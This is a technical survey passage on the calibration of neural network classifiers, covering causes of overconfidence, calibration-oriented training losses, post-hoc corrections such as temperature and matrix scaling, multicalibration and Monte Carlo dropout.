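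The last layer is different because no normalisation follows it and its weights scale the logits directly. *FixNorm* (2021) points out that the learning-rate account does not cover such layers, and that applying or omitting decay there clearly changes results. The usual uniform decay rate may do little to restrain their weights. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) tested a small network with two normalised layers and an unnormalised output layer. At every decay rate tested, weights shrank much more in the normalised layers, where shrinkage could not directly lower confidence, than in the output layer.

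Batch normalisation may therefore worsen calibration by weakening weight decay's restraint on the logits, but nobody has established that this explains the 2017 result. Guo and colleagues found it hard to say how batch normalisation affects a network's final predictions. Their weight-decay experiment also complicates this explanation, because more decay improved the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet that had batch normalisation. The improvement must have come through the output layer, the learned gains or the learning rate.

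The link between logit scale and overconfidence has better support, because researchers have changed the scale directly. In *Revisiting Explicit Regularization in Neural Networks for Well-Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty*, Joo and Chung (2020) first increased weight decay in a ResNet. NLL and ECE improved up to a rate of 0.001, ten times the usual value, but at 0.003 and above the weights collapsed to zero. Even at 0.001, the logits were much larger than would have minimised test NLL. They then penalised the size of the logits directly. For a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a penalty on the squared logits reduced their average size from 43.8 to 10.6 and ECE from 13.95% to 5.52%. NLL fell from 1.31 to 1.07, and accuracy rose from 74.6% to 75.8%. The penalty may have changed other things as well, but this experiment is much closer to a causal test than a comparison of architectures is.

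### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation computes the mean and standard deviation across the units of a layer instead of across the batch. It too cancels any overall rescaling of the weights before it. Many transformers apply it immediately before the output layer. Apart from the effect of the learned gains, the vector that reaches the output layer then has a nearly fixed length, so the logits can become very large only if the gains or the output weights do.

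Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, show that if the entries of the final vector and the strength of the output weights are bounded, the largest possible logits grow with the square root of the vector's dimension. This sets a minimum on the output's entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. The minimum is higher for vectors with fewer dimensions and for larger vocabularies, so a small language model with a vocabulary of hundreds of thousands of word pieces has less capacity to be overconfident.

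*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removed layer normalisation from versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and trained them further to compensate. GPT-2 Medium became overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions dropped from 2.86 to 2.53, and its ECE rose from about 0.019 to 0.034.

The cause appears to be a few "confidence neurons" in the last block, which have large weights and add nearly the same amount to every logit. Adding the same amount to every logit would normally leave the softmax output unchanged. But layer normalisation divides by the size of the whole vector, so a large contribution from one of these neurons shrinks the rest of the vector and spreads out the probabilities. In the model without layer normalisation, the neurons were still there but had no effect.

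Normalisation therefore helped keep GPT-2's confidence down, the opposite of what Guo and colleagues saw with batch normalisation. But GPT-2 had learned to rely on normalisation before the researchers removed it, and a model trained without it from the start might have learned another way to control its confidence. The theorem of Ziomek and colleagues about bounded outputs concerns inputs far from the training data and has little bearing on calibration for familiar ones.

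### Whether larger networks are still worse calibrated

By 2021 the trend had weakened. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families on ImageNet. Some of the most accurate were also among the best calibrated, notably vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, neither of which uses convolutions. Within most families the larger models still had somewhat higher calibration error, most clearly after temperature scaling had removed general over- or underconfidence. But they were also more accurate, and the differences between families were too big for size to explain. At any given accuracy, vision transformers were better calibrated than BiT, a family of large ResNets.

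The amount of pretraining data didn't explain the differences either. Minderer and colleagues compared BiT networks pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. One network's ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 respectively. Longer pretraining made networks more accurate but less well calibrated, which fits the logit-growth account. The researchers speculate that architecture itself matters, particularly how a network handles spatial structure. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixer also use layer normalisation, while older convolutional networks use batch normalisation, and the study can't separate the effect of normalisation from that of other differences between these networks.

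Tao and colleagues studied far more designs, though smaller ones. Their 117,702 networks come from 39,234 architectures, each trained on three datasets. When they widened all the layers together from 8 to 64 filters, ECE changed only modestly on CIFAR-10 but rose from about 3% to 8% on the reduced ImageNet. As total network size grew, calibration first worsened and then improved on CIFAR-10, but kept getting worse on the reduced ImageNet.

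Part of the contrast probably follows from how ECE is calculated. If a network is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so the ECE cannot exceed the error rate, which is below 10% for good networks on CIFAR-10. An architecture's ECE rank on CIFAR-10 also had little relation to its rank on CIFAR-100. Among the 1,000 most accurate architectures, the ranks on CIFAR-10 and the reduced ImageNet were negatively correlated.

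A cleaner test of width came in 2026. Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026), in *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, trained 90 networks on CIFAR-100 in two families, a plain convolutional network and MobileNetV2, a design for phones. They varied only the width, with the same weight decay and 200 epochs for all, and repeated each run with five random seeds. Here is a selection of the results:

| Family | Parameters | Accuracy | ECE |
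|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 22,000 | 41.7% | 0.013 |
| Plain | 680,000 | 70.1% | 0.098 |
| Plain | 1.2 million | 71.8% | 0.110 |
| Plain | 4.7 million | 75.3% | 0.082 |
| MobileNetV2 | 214,000 | 51.9% | 0.016 |
| MobileNetV2 | 1.5 million | 65.9% | 0.045 |
| MobileNetV2 | 9.0 million | 70.0% | 0.059 |
| MobileNetV2 | 19.8 million | 70.2% | 0.072 |

The paper presents these results as partly contradicting Guo and colleagues, but the two agree over most of the range, with the smallest networks best calibrated and ECE rising with width. The only new finding is that ECE fell in the widest plain networks. Their lower error rate doesn't fully explain this, since ECE also fell as a share of the error rate, from 39% to 33%. The comparison between families is more instructive, because the MobileNetV2 with 9.0 million parameters was about as accurate as the plain network with 680,000 but had a much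 lower ECE, at 0.059 compared with 0.098.

Results for language models are just as mixed. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) made 15 comparisons between a smaller and a larger model of the same family on questions about medical images. The larger model was better calibrated in 8 and worse in 7. *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025) found that smaller models had better ECE but worse Brier scores on one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another.

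In theory, a very large network need not be overconfident. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) builds on a proof that a model is calibrated exactly when no simple adjustment of its confidence would lower its expected loss on new data. If a language model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%, lowering that confidence would reduce the loss, and training should already have made such an easy improvement. That training does so is an assumption, but a plausible one for language models before any instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions). In the paper's experiments, models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters at this stage were well calibrated when they answered directly in a word or a sentence.

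The argument concerns the loss on new data, whereas logits become inflated when a network minimises the loss on a training set it can fit almost perfectly. The two accounts are compatible if overconfidence depends on how closely the network has fitted its training examples. That would explain why a modest ResNet trained for hundreds of epochs on 50,000 images can be more overconfident than a huge language model trained on a vast amount of text. No single experiment has tested this across both kinds of network.

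### Training losses that lower confidence

Several changes to the training loss directly limit how large the logits grow. They require training or fine-tuning the network, but no extra forward passes at inference.

Label smoothing replaces the target of 1 for the true class with 1 − ε + ε/K, and the target of 0 for every other class with ε/K, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01. The loss on a training example is then lowest when the true class's logit exceeds each of the others by log 91, about 4.5, and a larger gap increases the loss. Huang and colleagues found that smoothing also improves calibration when fine-tuning language models. For LLaMA3-8B on a broad multiple-choice test, it lowered ECE from 0.050 to 0.012, while accuracy fell from 65.1% to 64.6%. Smoothing helped less in small models with large vocabularies, which were less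 overconfident without it.

Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability given to the true class, so examples that the network already classifies confidently count for very little. With γ = 3, the gradient is about 0.4% of the cross-entropy gradient at p = 0.9, compared with 87% at p = 0.3. This slows the growth of the logits but doesn't limit their size. In Mukhoti and colleagues' experiments, the last-layer weights of the focal-loss networks began larger than those of the cross-entropy network and became smaller as the cross-entropy network became miscalibrated. Unlike cross-entropy, focal loss is not a proper scoring rule, so minimising it doesn't generally recover the true probabilities where the labels are truly uncertain.

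Mixup trains on weighted averages of two inputs, with their labels averaged in the same proportions, so the targets are rarely exactly 0 or 1. Joo and Chung list it among the methods that earlier work found to improve calibration. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) describes logit normalisation, which divides each logit vector by its own length and by a fixed constant before computing the loss, so scaling up a logit vector does not change the training loss.

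These methods are less attractive if someone will correct the network's confidence after training anyway. Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, trained image and text classifiers with different losses and measured ECE before and after temperature scaling:

| Dataset | Training loss | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 90.5% | 6.43% | 0.95% |
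| CIFAR-10 | Label smoothing | 90.1% | 2.72% | 2.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | Focal loss | 87.8% | 3.00% | 1.39% |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 64.6% | 19.53% | 1.35% |
| CIFAR-100 | Label smoothing | 63.7% | 2.27% | 1.37% |
| CIFAR-100 | Focal loss | 60.4% | 2.34% | 2.14% |
| 20 Newsgroups | Cross-entropy | 72.9% | 20.82% | 3.11% |
| 20 Newsgroups | Label smoothing | 72.8% | 5.85% | 5.22% |
| 20 Newsgroups | Focal loss | 59.2% | 3.82% | 3.77% |

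Before correction, cross-entropy is by far the worst of the three losses on every dataset. After correction it is the best, although on CIFAR-100 it is practically tied with label smoothing. The researchers think the alternative losses mostly bring average confidence into line with average accuracy, but erase information about which examples are hard. A later correction can fix the average but can't restore that information. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* that most methods for improving confidence estimates, including popular calibration methods, also made it harder to detect misclassified examples.

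By contrast, Mukhoti and colleagues reported that focal loss followed by temperature scaling gave state-of-the-art calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. Some of the disagreement may come from how Wang and colleagues chose the strength of each loss. They used its ECE before correction, which led to strong focal losses that lowered accuracy by up to 14 points. A milder focal loss might have done better after correction. Their results are a good reason not to choose a training loss by its uncorrected ECE, but they don't show that focal loss is always inferior.

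Label smoothing and focal loss therefore make sense when the network's confidence can't be corrected after training, for example because there are no labelled data to hold out. The main risk is applying them too strongly. The best strength varied considerably between datasets, and small changes could raise ECE sharply. If some held-out data are available, the problem is easy to detect because the fitted temperature is below 1, which means the network has become underconfident. On CIFAR-10, the fitted temperature was 0.76 for focal loss, compared with 2.51 for cross-entropy.

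### What to infer from an architecture and what to measure

A network's training record is a better guide to its calibration than its architecture. Depth, width and parameter count are weak predictors on their own for current networks. If a network trained with cross-entropy gets nearly all its training examples right but does much worse on new ones, it is probably overconfident, and its error rate on new examples is a rough upper limit on its ECE. Long training and weak weight decay make overconfidence more likely. A network trained with label smoothing or focal loss could be either overconfident or underconfident.

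The remaining questions need labelled data from the intended use.

- Is the network still becoming overconfident? Plot held-out NLL by epoch, separately for right and wrong answers. If it rises only for the wrong ones while accuracy holds steady or improves, the logits are probably growing too large.
- Which of several networks is best calibrated? Test them on the task itself, since rankings did not carry over between datasets even for identical architectures.
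- Will a correction follow? Then compare the networks after fitting a temperature to each one. Tao and colleagues found almost no correlation between ECE before and after temperature scaling.
- Has anything changed since the last test? Measure again after fine-tuning a network, changing its width or removing a normalisation layer. Alnemari and colleagues advise validating at the exact size that will go into use, because in their experiments the smaller networks were less accurate, made mistakes on different images and had a different calibration error.

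## Correcting a trained network's confidence with held-out data

Instead of changing the training loss, we can leave a trained network as it is and learn a small function that converts its outputs into more accurate probabilities. This is known as post-hoc calibration, and the procedure is the same for every method:

1. Set aside some labelled examples before training.
2. Train the network, freeze its weights and record its logits on the held-out examples.
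3. Fit the correction to those logits and the true labels.
4. Compare NLL, accuracy and the reliability diagram before and after the correction, on test examples that played no part in the earlier steps.

Guo and colleagues point out that the held-out examples can be the same ones used to choose settings such as the learning rate. They must come from the same distribution as future inputs, because a correction can worsen calibration when the distribution shifts severely.

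### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T before the softmax. At T = 2, the logits 4, 2 and 0 from the earlier softmax example become 2, 1 and 0, and the top confidence falls from 0.87 to 0.67. The network's answer stays the same because the division doesn't change which logit is largest. As T grows, the confidence approaches 1/K for K classes, and as T shrinks towards zero, it approaches 1.

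An overconfident network needs a temperature T above 1, and an underconfident one needs a T below 1. Underconfidence is no longer unusual. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found it in three recent image classifiers tested on ImageNet. For one of them, ConvNeXt, temperature scaling lowered ECE from 0.094 to 0.016.

The best T is the one that minimises NLL on the held-out examples. With α = 1/T, an example with true class y has an NLL of log Σ exp(αz_k) − αz_y. The slope of this with respect to α is

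Σ q_k z_k − z_y,

where q_k is the corrected probability of class k. At the minimum the slopes average to zero, so the average logit of the true class must equal the average logit that the corrected probabilities predict. Suppose 100 held-out examples all have logits of 4, 2 and 0, and the true class is the first in 67 cases, the second in 24 and the third in 9. The true class's logit averages 3.16. The probabilities at T = 1 predict 3.70, which is too high, and those at T = 2 predict 3.15, so the best T is just under 2. NLL is convex in α, which means that a simple search can't get stuck in a false minimum, and fitting takes a fraction of a second.

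Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is a safer target for choosing the temperature T than expected calibration error (ECE), because ECE jumps whenever a prediction's confidence crosses the edge of a bin. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, nevertheless suggests minimising ECE.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) found in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* that Guo and colleagues' original code had trouble converging, even though the fit is simple. Across 1,365 experiments on tabular data, it raised the Brier score by 0.011 on average, while two other implementations lowered it by 0.002. The code now has a fix, but older copies may still contain the fault.

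### Platt, vector and matrix scaling

Platt scaling is an older method for two classes. It takes the logit z of the positive class (the logarithm of its odds) and returns

1 / (1 + exp(−(az + b))).

The multiplier a scales the logit, as 1/T does, and b shifts every prediction in the same direction. The shift matters when the class frequencies in training differ from those in practice. Suppose a network for detecting a rare disease counts each positive example nine times during training. A patient whose true risk is 10% has odds of 1 to 9, but the network learns odds of 1 to 1 and returns 0.5, a logit of zero. Dividing by a temperature leaves that logit at zero, but adding b = −2.2 restores the 10%. The shift also changes the predicted class for patients near the 0.5 threshold.

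*The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) reports a related failure in ensembles of decision trees trained with class weights to predict which telephone customers would leave. Temperature scaling could not correct the ensembles' probabilities, which clustered around two peaks.

If the logit z has a normal distribution within each class, then by Bayes' theorem the true log-odds are a quadratic function of z. The coefficient of z² is 1/(2σ₋²) − 1/(2σ₊²), where σ₋² and σ₊² are the variances of z in the negative and positive classes. If the variances are equal, this coefficient is zero and Platt scaling, which has two parameters, is exactly right. Otherwise quadratic scaling, which adds a third parameter, fits better. In Berta and colleagues' 2025 experiments, the two methods did about equally well with few held-out examples, and quadratic scaling did better with more.

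Vector scaling extends Platt scaling to K classes by giving each class its own multiplier and shift. Matrix scaling computes each corrected logit from all K original ones, so it can account for confusion between particular classes, such as cats and dogs.

These methods can use the logarithms of the output probabilities instead of the logits, because the two differ only by a constant for each input, which the softmax cancels. In the CalArena benchmark, Berta and colleagues found that temperature scaling gave the same Brier score to about five decimal places with either input. Vector scaling on ImageNet did much worse with raw logits, because its separate multipliers for each class stop the constant from cancelling, which adds noise.

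### Histogram binning, isotonic regression and splines

The scaling methods assume a particular shape for the correction. Three other methods let the held-out data determine it.

Histogram binning divides the confidence range into bins and replaces each confidence with the fraction of held-out predictions in its bin that were correct. If 100 held-out predictions have confidence between 0.8 and 0.9 and 70 of them are correct, every later confidence in that range becomes 0.70.

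Isotonic regression also produces a step function, but the edges of the steps depend on the data. It finds the non-decreasing function with the smallest squared error. Suppose predictions of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 have the outcomes 0, 1, 0 and 1. The middle two outcomes are in the wrong order, so the algorithm pools them and assigns both predictions the average outcome. The corrected values are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. This example shows two weaknesses: predictions that used to differ are now tied, and the lowest and highest values are exactly 0 and 1. If an event with a corrected probability of 0 later occurs even once, NLL becomes infinite.

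Spline calibration fits a smooth curve S instead of a step function. A penalty on curvature, λ∫S″(x)² dx, keeps S from following noise in the data too closely.

All three methods work on one probability at a time. With more than two classes, the usual approach is to fit a separate function for each class and rescale the results so that they sum to one. This can change which class has the highest probability.

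| Correction | Parameters for K classes | With 100 classes | Can the predicted class change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | No |
| Platt scaling | 2 for two classes, 2K if fitted class by class | 200 | Yes |
| Vector scaling | 2K | 200 | Yes |
| Matrix scaling | K(K + 1) | 10,100 | Yes |
| Histogram binning | One per bin and class | 1,000 with ten bins | Yes |
| Isotonic regression | One per step and class | Depends on the data | Yes, except in special versions |
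| Spline calibration | One curve per class | Depends on the penalty | Yes |

### Which correction works best

The 2017 comparison by Guo and colleagues made temperature scaling the default. A 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5%. Temperature scaling reduced it to 1.3%, as did vector scaling, whose 100 multipliers were nearly equal. Matrix scaling fit 10,100 parameters to 5,000 held-out images and overfitted badly, raising ECE to 25.5% and the error rate from 27.8% to 38.8%. Histogram binning lowered ECE to 2.7% but raised the error rate to 34.8%.

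More recent work makes the larger models usable by regularizing them. Structured matrix scaling, from the 2025 paper by Berta and colleagues, first fits a temperature and then a full matrix, with penalties that keep the matrix close to one that leaves the logits unchanged. The penalties grow with the number of parameters and shrink with the number of held-out examples. In CalArena, Berta and colleagues compared the method with other corrections on image classifiers. The table gives the average reduction in Brier score, multiplied by 100, so a negative number means the correction made the score worse.

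| Correction | Six smaller image datasets (20 experiments) | ImageNet, 1,000 classes (8 experiments) |
|---|---|---|
| Structured matrix scaling | 5.17 | Too slow |
| Vector scaling | 4.83 | 0.00 |
| Spline calibration | 4.39 | Too slow |
| Isotonic regression | 4.16 | −1.46 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.09 | 0.32 |
| Ensemble temperature scaling | 4.06 | 0.42 |
| Histogram binning, equal-mass bins | −5.10 | −65.06 |
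| Matrix scaling | −10.12 | Too slow |

On the smaller datasets, a single temperature achieved almost 80% of the best method's improvement. On ImageNet, ensemble temperature scaling worked best. It takes a weighted average of the temperature-scaled probabilities, the original probabilities and a uniform probability of 1/K for each of the K classes, with weights fitted on the held-out data. For two-class problems, the best methods across all the benchmarks were quadratic scaling, Platt scaling and beta calibration, a three-parameter relative of Platt scaling. Platt scaling should use logits or log-odds as input. On two-class image tasks, it reduced the Brier score by 0.034 with these inputs, but by only 0.011 with probabilities, which the popular software library scikit-learn uses.

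Hekler and colleagues got a different result on ImageNet, where isotonic regression and splines consistently beat temperature scaling. Their version of isotonic regression preserves the predicted class, whereas CalArena fitted 1,000 separate functions, one per class. They also used ECE as their main score, rather than the Brier score. The two results are compatible if a flexible function helps but fitting a separate one for each class does not.

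*Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (Virdee, 2026) compares isotonic regression with temperature scaling under four conditions, and isotonic regression also looks weak there. The comparison uses the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted log-odds have the right spread and lower when they are too extreme. Temperature scaling had slopes of 0.76 to 0.95, and isotonic regression had slopes of 0.14 to 0.27. Steps at or near 0 and 1 in the fitted isotonic function would produce this pattern, though all four conditions come from a single dataset.

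### How much held-out data each correction needs

The number of parameters a method fits is a rough guide to how many held-out examples it needs. In the example with logits of 4, 2 and 0, the corrected top confidence has a standard error of about 4 percentage points with 100 held-out examples and 1.4 points with 1,000. Fitting a temperature therefore takes between a few hundred and a thousand examples, and Platt scaling doesn't take many more.

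Histogram binning needs a large held-out set because it estimates each bin's accuracy only from the examples in that bin. A bin with 80% accuracy needs 400 examples for a standard error of 2 percentage points, so ten bins need about 4,000. Isotonic regression needs a similar amount. Fitting each class separately requires even more data, because 5,000 held-out images from CIFAR-100 include only about 50 of each class.

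Matrix scaling without penalties needs many more examples than its K(K + 1) parameters, where K is the number of classes, so it is rarely practical beyond about ten classes. The structured version adapts to the amount of data. In the 2025 experiments, Berta and colleagues grouped 65 datasets by the number of held-out examples and found that the structured version ranked best on average in every group.

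### What a single temperature cannot repair

Suppose a hospital has two scanners that supply equal numbers of scans, and a two-class network gives every answer a confidence of 0.8. It is right on 90% of scans from scanner A and 70% of those from scanner B. Overall accuracy is 80%, so the fitted temperature is 1 and the confidences stay the same. More flexible functions of the confidence can't correct the error either, because the network's output is identical for both scanners. Perez-Lebel and colleagues measured this kind of error, which is called grouping loss.

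Confidence errors that differ between classes are easier to correct, because the predicted class can be read from the output. Vector scaling can lower the network's confidence in "cat" and raise it in "dog", while temperature scaling can only raise both or lower both.

Temperature scaling also does little to identify doubtful answers. With two classes, it can't change their ranking by confidence. With more classes it occasionally can, because a high temperature lowers confidence more for an answer with several moderate rivals than for one with a single close rival. For example, logits of 10, 9 and 0 give a confidence of 0.73, and logits of 1.75, 0 and 0 give 0.74. At T = 2, these become 0.62 and 0.55, which reverses the order. Such reversals are a side effect of the fit and aren't guaranteed to improve the ranking.

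### Calibration within groups

Multicalibration requires the predictions to be calibrated within each of many groups, which may overlap. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, define it for two-class problems. Let h(X) be 1 if input X belongs to a group, let g(f(X)) be 1 if the prediction f(X) falls in a certain interval, and let Y be the outcome. The predictor is multicalibrated if, for every group and every interval,

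|E[h(X) g(f(X)) (Y − f(X))]|

is at most a small tolerance, which may depend on the group.

The original algorithm, as *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) describes it, repeatedly finds a violation and patches it. In the scanner example, it would raise the confidence to 0.9 for scanner A and lower it to 0.7 for scanner B. Patching a gap of size d in a share w of the cases lowers the expected Brier score by wd², here 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005 for each scanner. The score can't fall below zero, so the process must eventually stop. The patches can also improve discrimination, because they use information that the network's output lacked. In the example, the AUROC for detecting errors rises from 0.5, when both scanners' answers had the same confidence, to 0.66.

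The main drawback is the amount of held-out data this correction needs. Twenty groups with ten intervals each make 200 cells, and if the groups don't overlap, 5,000 held-out examples leave only 25 per cell. At an accuracy of 70%, the standard error in such a cell is 9 percentage points, so many of the apparent violations would be noise. The correction also complicates the system. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) notes that the software must store the list of patches and apply them one by one to each new input. Someone also has to decide in advance which groups matter.

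Meta's MCGrad removes that last requirement. It trains a series of small decision trees on the input's features and the model's own prediction, so the trees themselves find the regions where the prediction is off. Correcting one region can make predictions worse in another, so the algorithm runs several rounds, each starting from the previous round's predictions. It stops when the loss on separate validation data rises, and if the first round raises it, the original model stays unchanged. Tax and colleagues report that MCGrad significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models in live tests at Meta. In a separate set of more than 120 models, it improved NLL for 89% and ECE for 86%. These models had far more data than most users can set aside.

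With less data, the benefit of multicalibration is doubtful. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) reports about 40,000 experiments on tabular, image and language data. Models that were well calibrated overall tended to be reasonably well calibrated within groups too. The uncorrected models could train on the examples that the others had to hold out, as they could in practice. On some tasks, ordinary isotonic regression left smaller group errors than a multicalibration algorithm did. A separate reliability diagram for each important group will show whether multicalibration is worthwhile.

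### When to use a correction, and how to tell that it has failed

Temperature scaling should be the first method to try when a classifier's confidence is generally too high or too low and a few hundred labelled examples are available. It adds almost nothing to the running time and can't reduce accuracy. Platt scaling is a better first choice for two classes, especially if training used class weights. With several thousand held-out examples and up to about 200 classes, structured matrix scaling is worth comparing with temperature scaling. If the network's confidence poorly separates right answers from wrong ones, none of these corrections will help much, and fixing the problem requires new information, such as group membership, or a different uncertainty method.

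A well-calibrated model may need no correction. On CalArena's multiclass tasks with recent tabular models, no method lowered the average Brier score by more than 0.0003, and temperature scaling slightly raised it.

The clearest sign that a correction has failed is a test NLL or Brier score no better than before. If the loss fell sharply on the held-out data but not on the test data, the correction has overfitted and needs fewer parameters or a stronger penalty. If ECE falls but the Brier score or accuracy gets worse, the correction has usually discarded useful differences between predictions, as histogram binning did on CIFAR-100.

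An extreme temperature is another warning sign. If the network gets every held-out example right, NLL keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the fit pushes the predicted probabilities toward 0 or 1. Using more held-out examples or smoothing the labels slightly prevents this. If separate reliability diagrams show some classes or groups above the diagonal and others below it, the next step is vector scaling for classes or a separate correction for each large group.

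## Measuring uncertainty by leaving dropout on

Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) runs a trained network several times on the same input, switching off random units each time, and measures how much the answers vary. This gets extra information from the same trained weights, whereas a correction fitted to held-out data can only adjust the probabilities the network already returns.

Dropout was originally a way to reduce overfitting. At each training step it sets a random selection of units to zero, often half of those in a layer, so the network can't depend on any particular combination of units. After training, practitioners usually switch dropout off and multiply each weight by the probability of keeping the unit that feeds it, so that the next layer receives values of the same average size as before. Many programs instead enlarge the surviving values during training, which has the same effect.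 The full network then gives a single prediction that approximates the average over all the thinned networks dropout could produce. This prediction doesn't show how much the thinned networks' predictions vary, and Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 to recover that information by leaving dropout on.

### The algorithm

1. Switch on the dropout layers and leave everything else in its normal operating mode.
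2. Run the same input through the network T times, switching off a new random selection of units each time.
3. Use the mean of the T outputs as the prediction and their standard deviation as the measure of uncertainty.

Suppose five passes on a scan give tumour probabilities of 0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7. Their mean is 0.6 and their standard deviation is 0.26. On another scan, all five passes give 0.6. The mean is the same but the standard deviation is zero, so the second prediction depends much less on which units are active.

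Another way to summarise the passes is the variation ratio, which is the share of passes that disagree with the most common answer. It is 0.4 for the first scan, where two of the five passes favour "no tumour", and 0 for the second. Entropy can also separate disagreement between passes from uncertainty within each pass, as it does for an ensemble.

A single layer shows where the spread comes from. Let p be the probability of keeping a unit, so that the dropout rate is 1 − p, and let unit i contribute c_i to a logit when dropout is off. If the program divides the surviving contributions by p, the mean over many passes is Σ c_i and the variance is

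((1 − p) / p) × Σ c_i².

With p = 0.5, four units that contribute 1 each give a logit with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. A hundred units that contribute 0.04 each give the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.4. So the spread is large when an answer depends on a few strong contributions, and if all the contributions grow, it grows in proportion.

### Why the passes can stand in for a posterior

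Gal and Ghahramani treat dropout as variational inference, which replaces an intractable posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. Their Bayesian model is a deep Gaussian process, which puts a probability distribution directly on functions. Their argument for regression has five steps.

1. Let M be a learned weight matrix and z a list of independent random values, each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Switching off a unit zeroes one column of M, so each pass uses a random matrix W = M · diag(z). The distribution of W, called q, is the approximate posterior. Training can adjust M, but p stays fixed.
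2. The aim is to bring q as close as possible to the true posterior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is equivalent to minimising the expected value of −log p(Y | X, W) under q, plus the KL divergence between q and the prior. The first term rewards fitting the training outputs Y from the inputs X, and the second penalises departures from the prior.
3. One random mask per training example gives an unbiased estimate of the first term. If the noise in the data is Gaussian with precision τ (one divided by its variance), each example contributes (τ/2)(y − ŷ)² plus a constant, where y is the true value and ŷ is the output of the thinned network.
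4. If the prior on each weight is Gaussian with variance 1/l², the second term is approximately (p l²/2)‖M‖² plus a constant, where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The approximation requires a layer with many units.
5. Dividing everything by τN, where N is the number of training examples, gives

(1/2N) Σ (y − ŷ)² + (p l² / (2Nτ)) ‖M‖².

This is the ordinary dropout loss for regression, with a weight decay of λ = p l²/(2Nτ). Training with dropout and weight decay therefore already minimises the variational objective, up to the approximations. Solving for the noise precision gives

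τ = p l² / (2Nλ).

The remaining symbol, l, is the prior length-scale, which expresses how quickly the user expects the function to vary. A small l allows large weights and rapid variation. Gal and Ghahramani extend the argument to classification, with cross-entropy as the loss and τ set to 1.

For regression, the variance of a prediction is the variance across the passes plus 1/τ. If the passes have a standard deviation of 0.3 and τ is 4, the total variance is 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34, or a standard deviation of 0.58. The 1/τ term is the same for every input. Kendall and Gal's later version replaces it with a variance that the network predicts for each input.

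### What the formula implies about weight decay

Under this interpretation, weight decay encodes an assumption about noise, so it can't be tuned freely for accuracy. With p = 0.9, l = 1, N = 1,000 and λ = 0.0001, the formula gives τ = 4.5, or noise with a standard deviation of 0.47. With 10,000 examples and the same λ, τ drops to 0.45 and the implied standard deviation rises to 1.49. More data of the same kind can't make the measurements noisier, so λ should have fallen tenfold. The formula also implies that the decay on weights subject to dropout should be proportional to the probability of keeping them.

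In their regression tests, Gal and Ghahramani set l from the range of the data, searched for the τ that gave the best likelihood on validation data, and then computed λ. Someone who starts from an existing network has to compute τ from λ instead, and a λ chosen for accuracy may imply an absurd noise level. In that case it is better to estimate the noise from held-out errors. It is also easy to confuse the probability of keeping a unit with the dropout rate, since later papers and much software use p for the rate. At a rate of 0.1, that error makes τ nine times too small.

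### The original experiments

In the best-known experiment, Gal and Ghahramani trained networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, then extrapolated beyond them. Far beyond the data, the network with dropout switched off predicted an implausible value without any indication of uncertainty. With dropout left on, the mean prediction was just as poor, but the predictions varied widely. None of the models continued the seasonal cycle.

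With the ReLU activation function, the spread kept growing with distance from the data, while with tanh, which flattens out at −1 and 1, it stayed bounded. The formula for a single layer suggests that this is because only the ReLU units' contributions grow without limit. The tanh spread was so narrow that the published plot shows eight standard deviations, compared with two for the ReLU network.

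Growing spread doesn't fully correct the overconfidence of ReLU classifiers far from the data. Each thinned network is a ReLU network, so by Hein and colleagues' theorem its confidence still approaches 1 as the input moves away from the data in almost any direction. The averaged confidence therefore approaches the share of thinned networks that choose the same class. It approaches 0.7 if 70% of them choose class A, and 1 if they all do.

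For classification, Gal and Ghahramani trained a LeNet on handwritten digits, with a dropout rate of 0.5 before the last layer, and tested it on twelve images of a "1" at increasing rotations. The network classified the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. Over 100 passes, the top class's logits stayed above those of the other classes when the digit was upright. In the middle of the sequence the ranges overlapped, and the softmax output for a single class could fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1. The example clearly shows the intended behaviour, but one digit isn't enough to establish how often the spread identifies errors.

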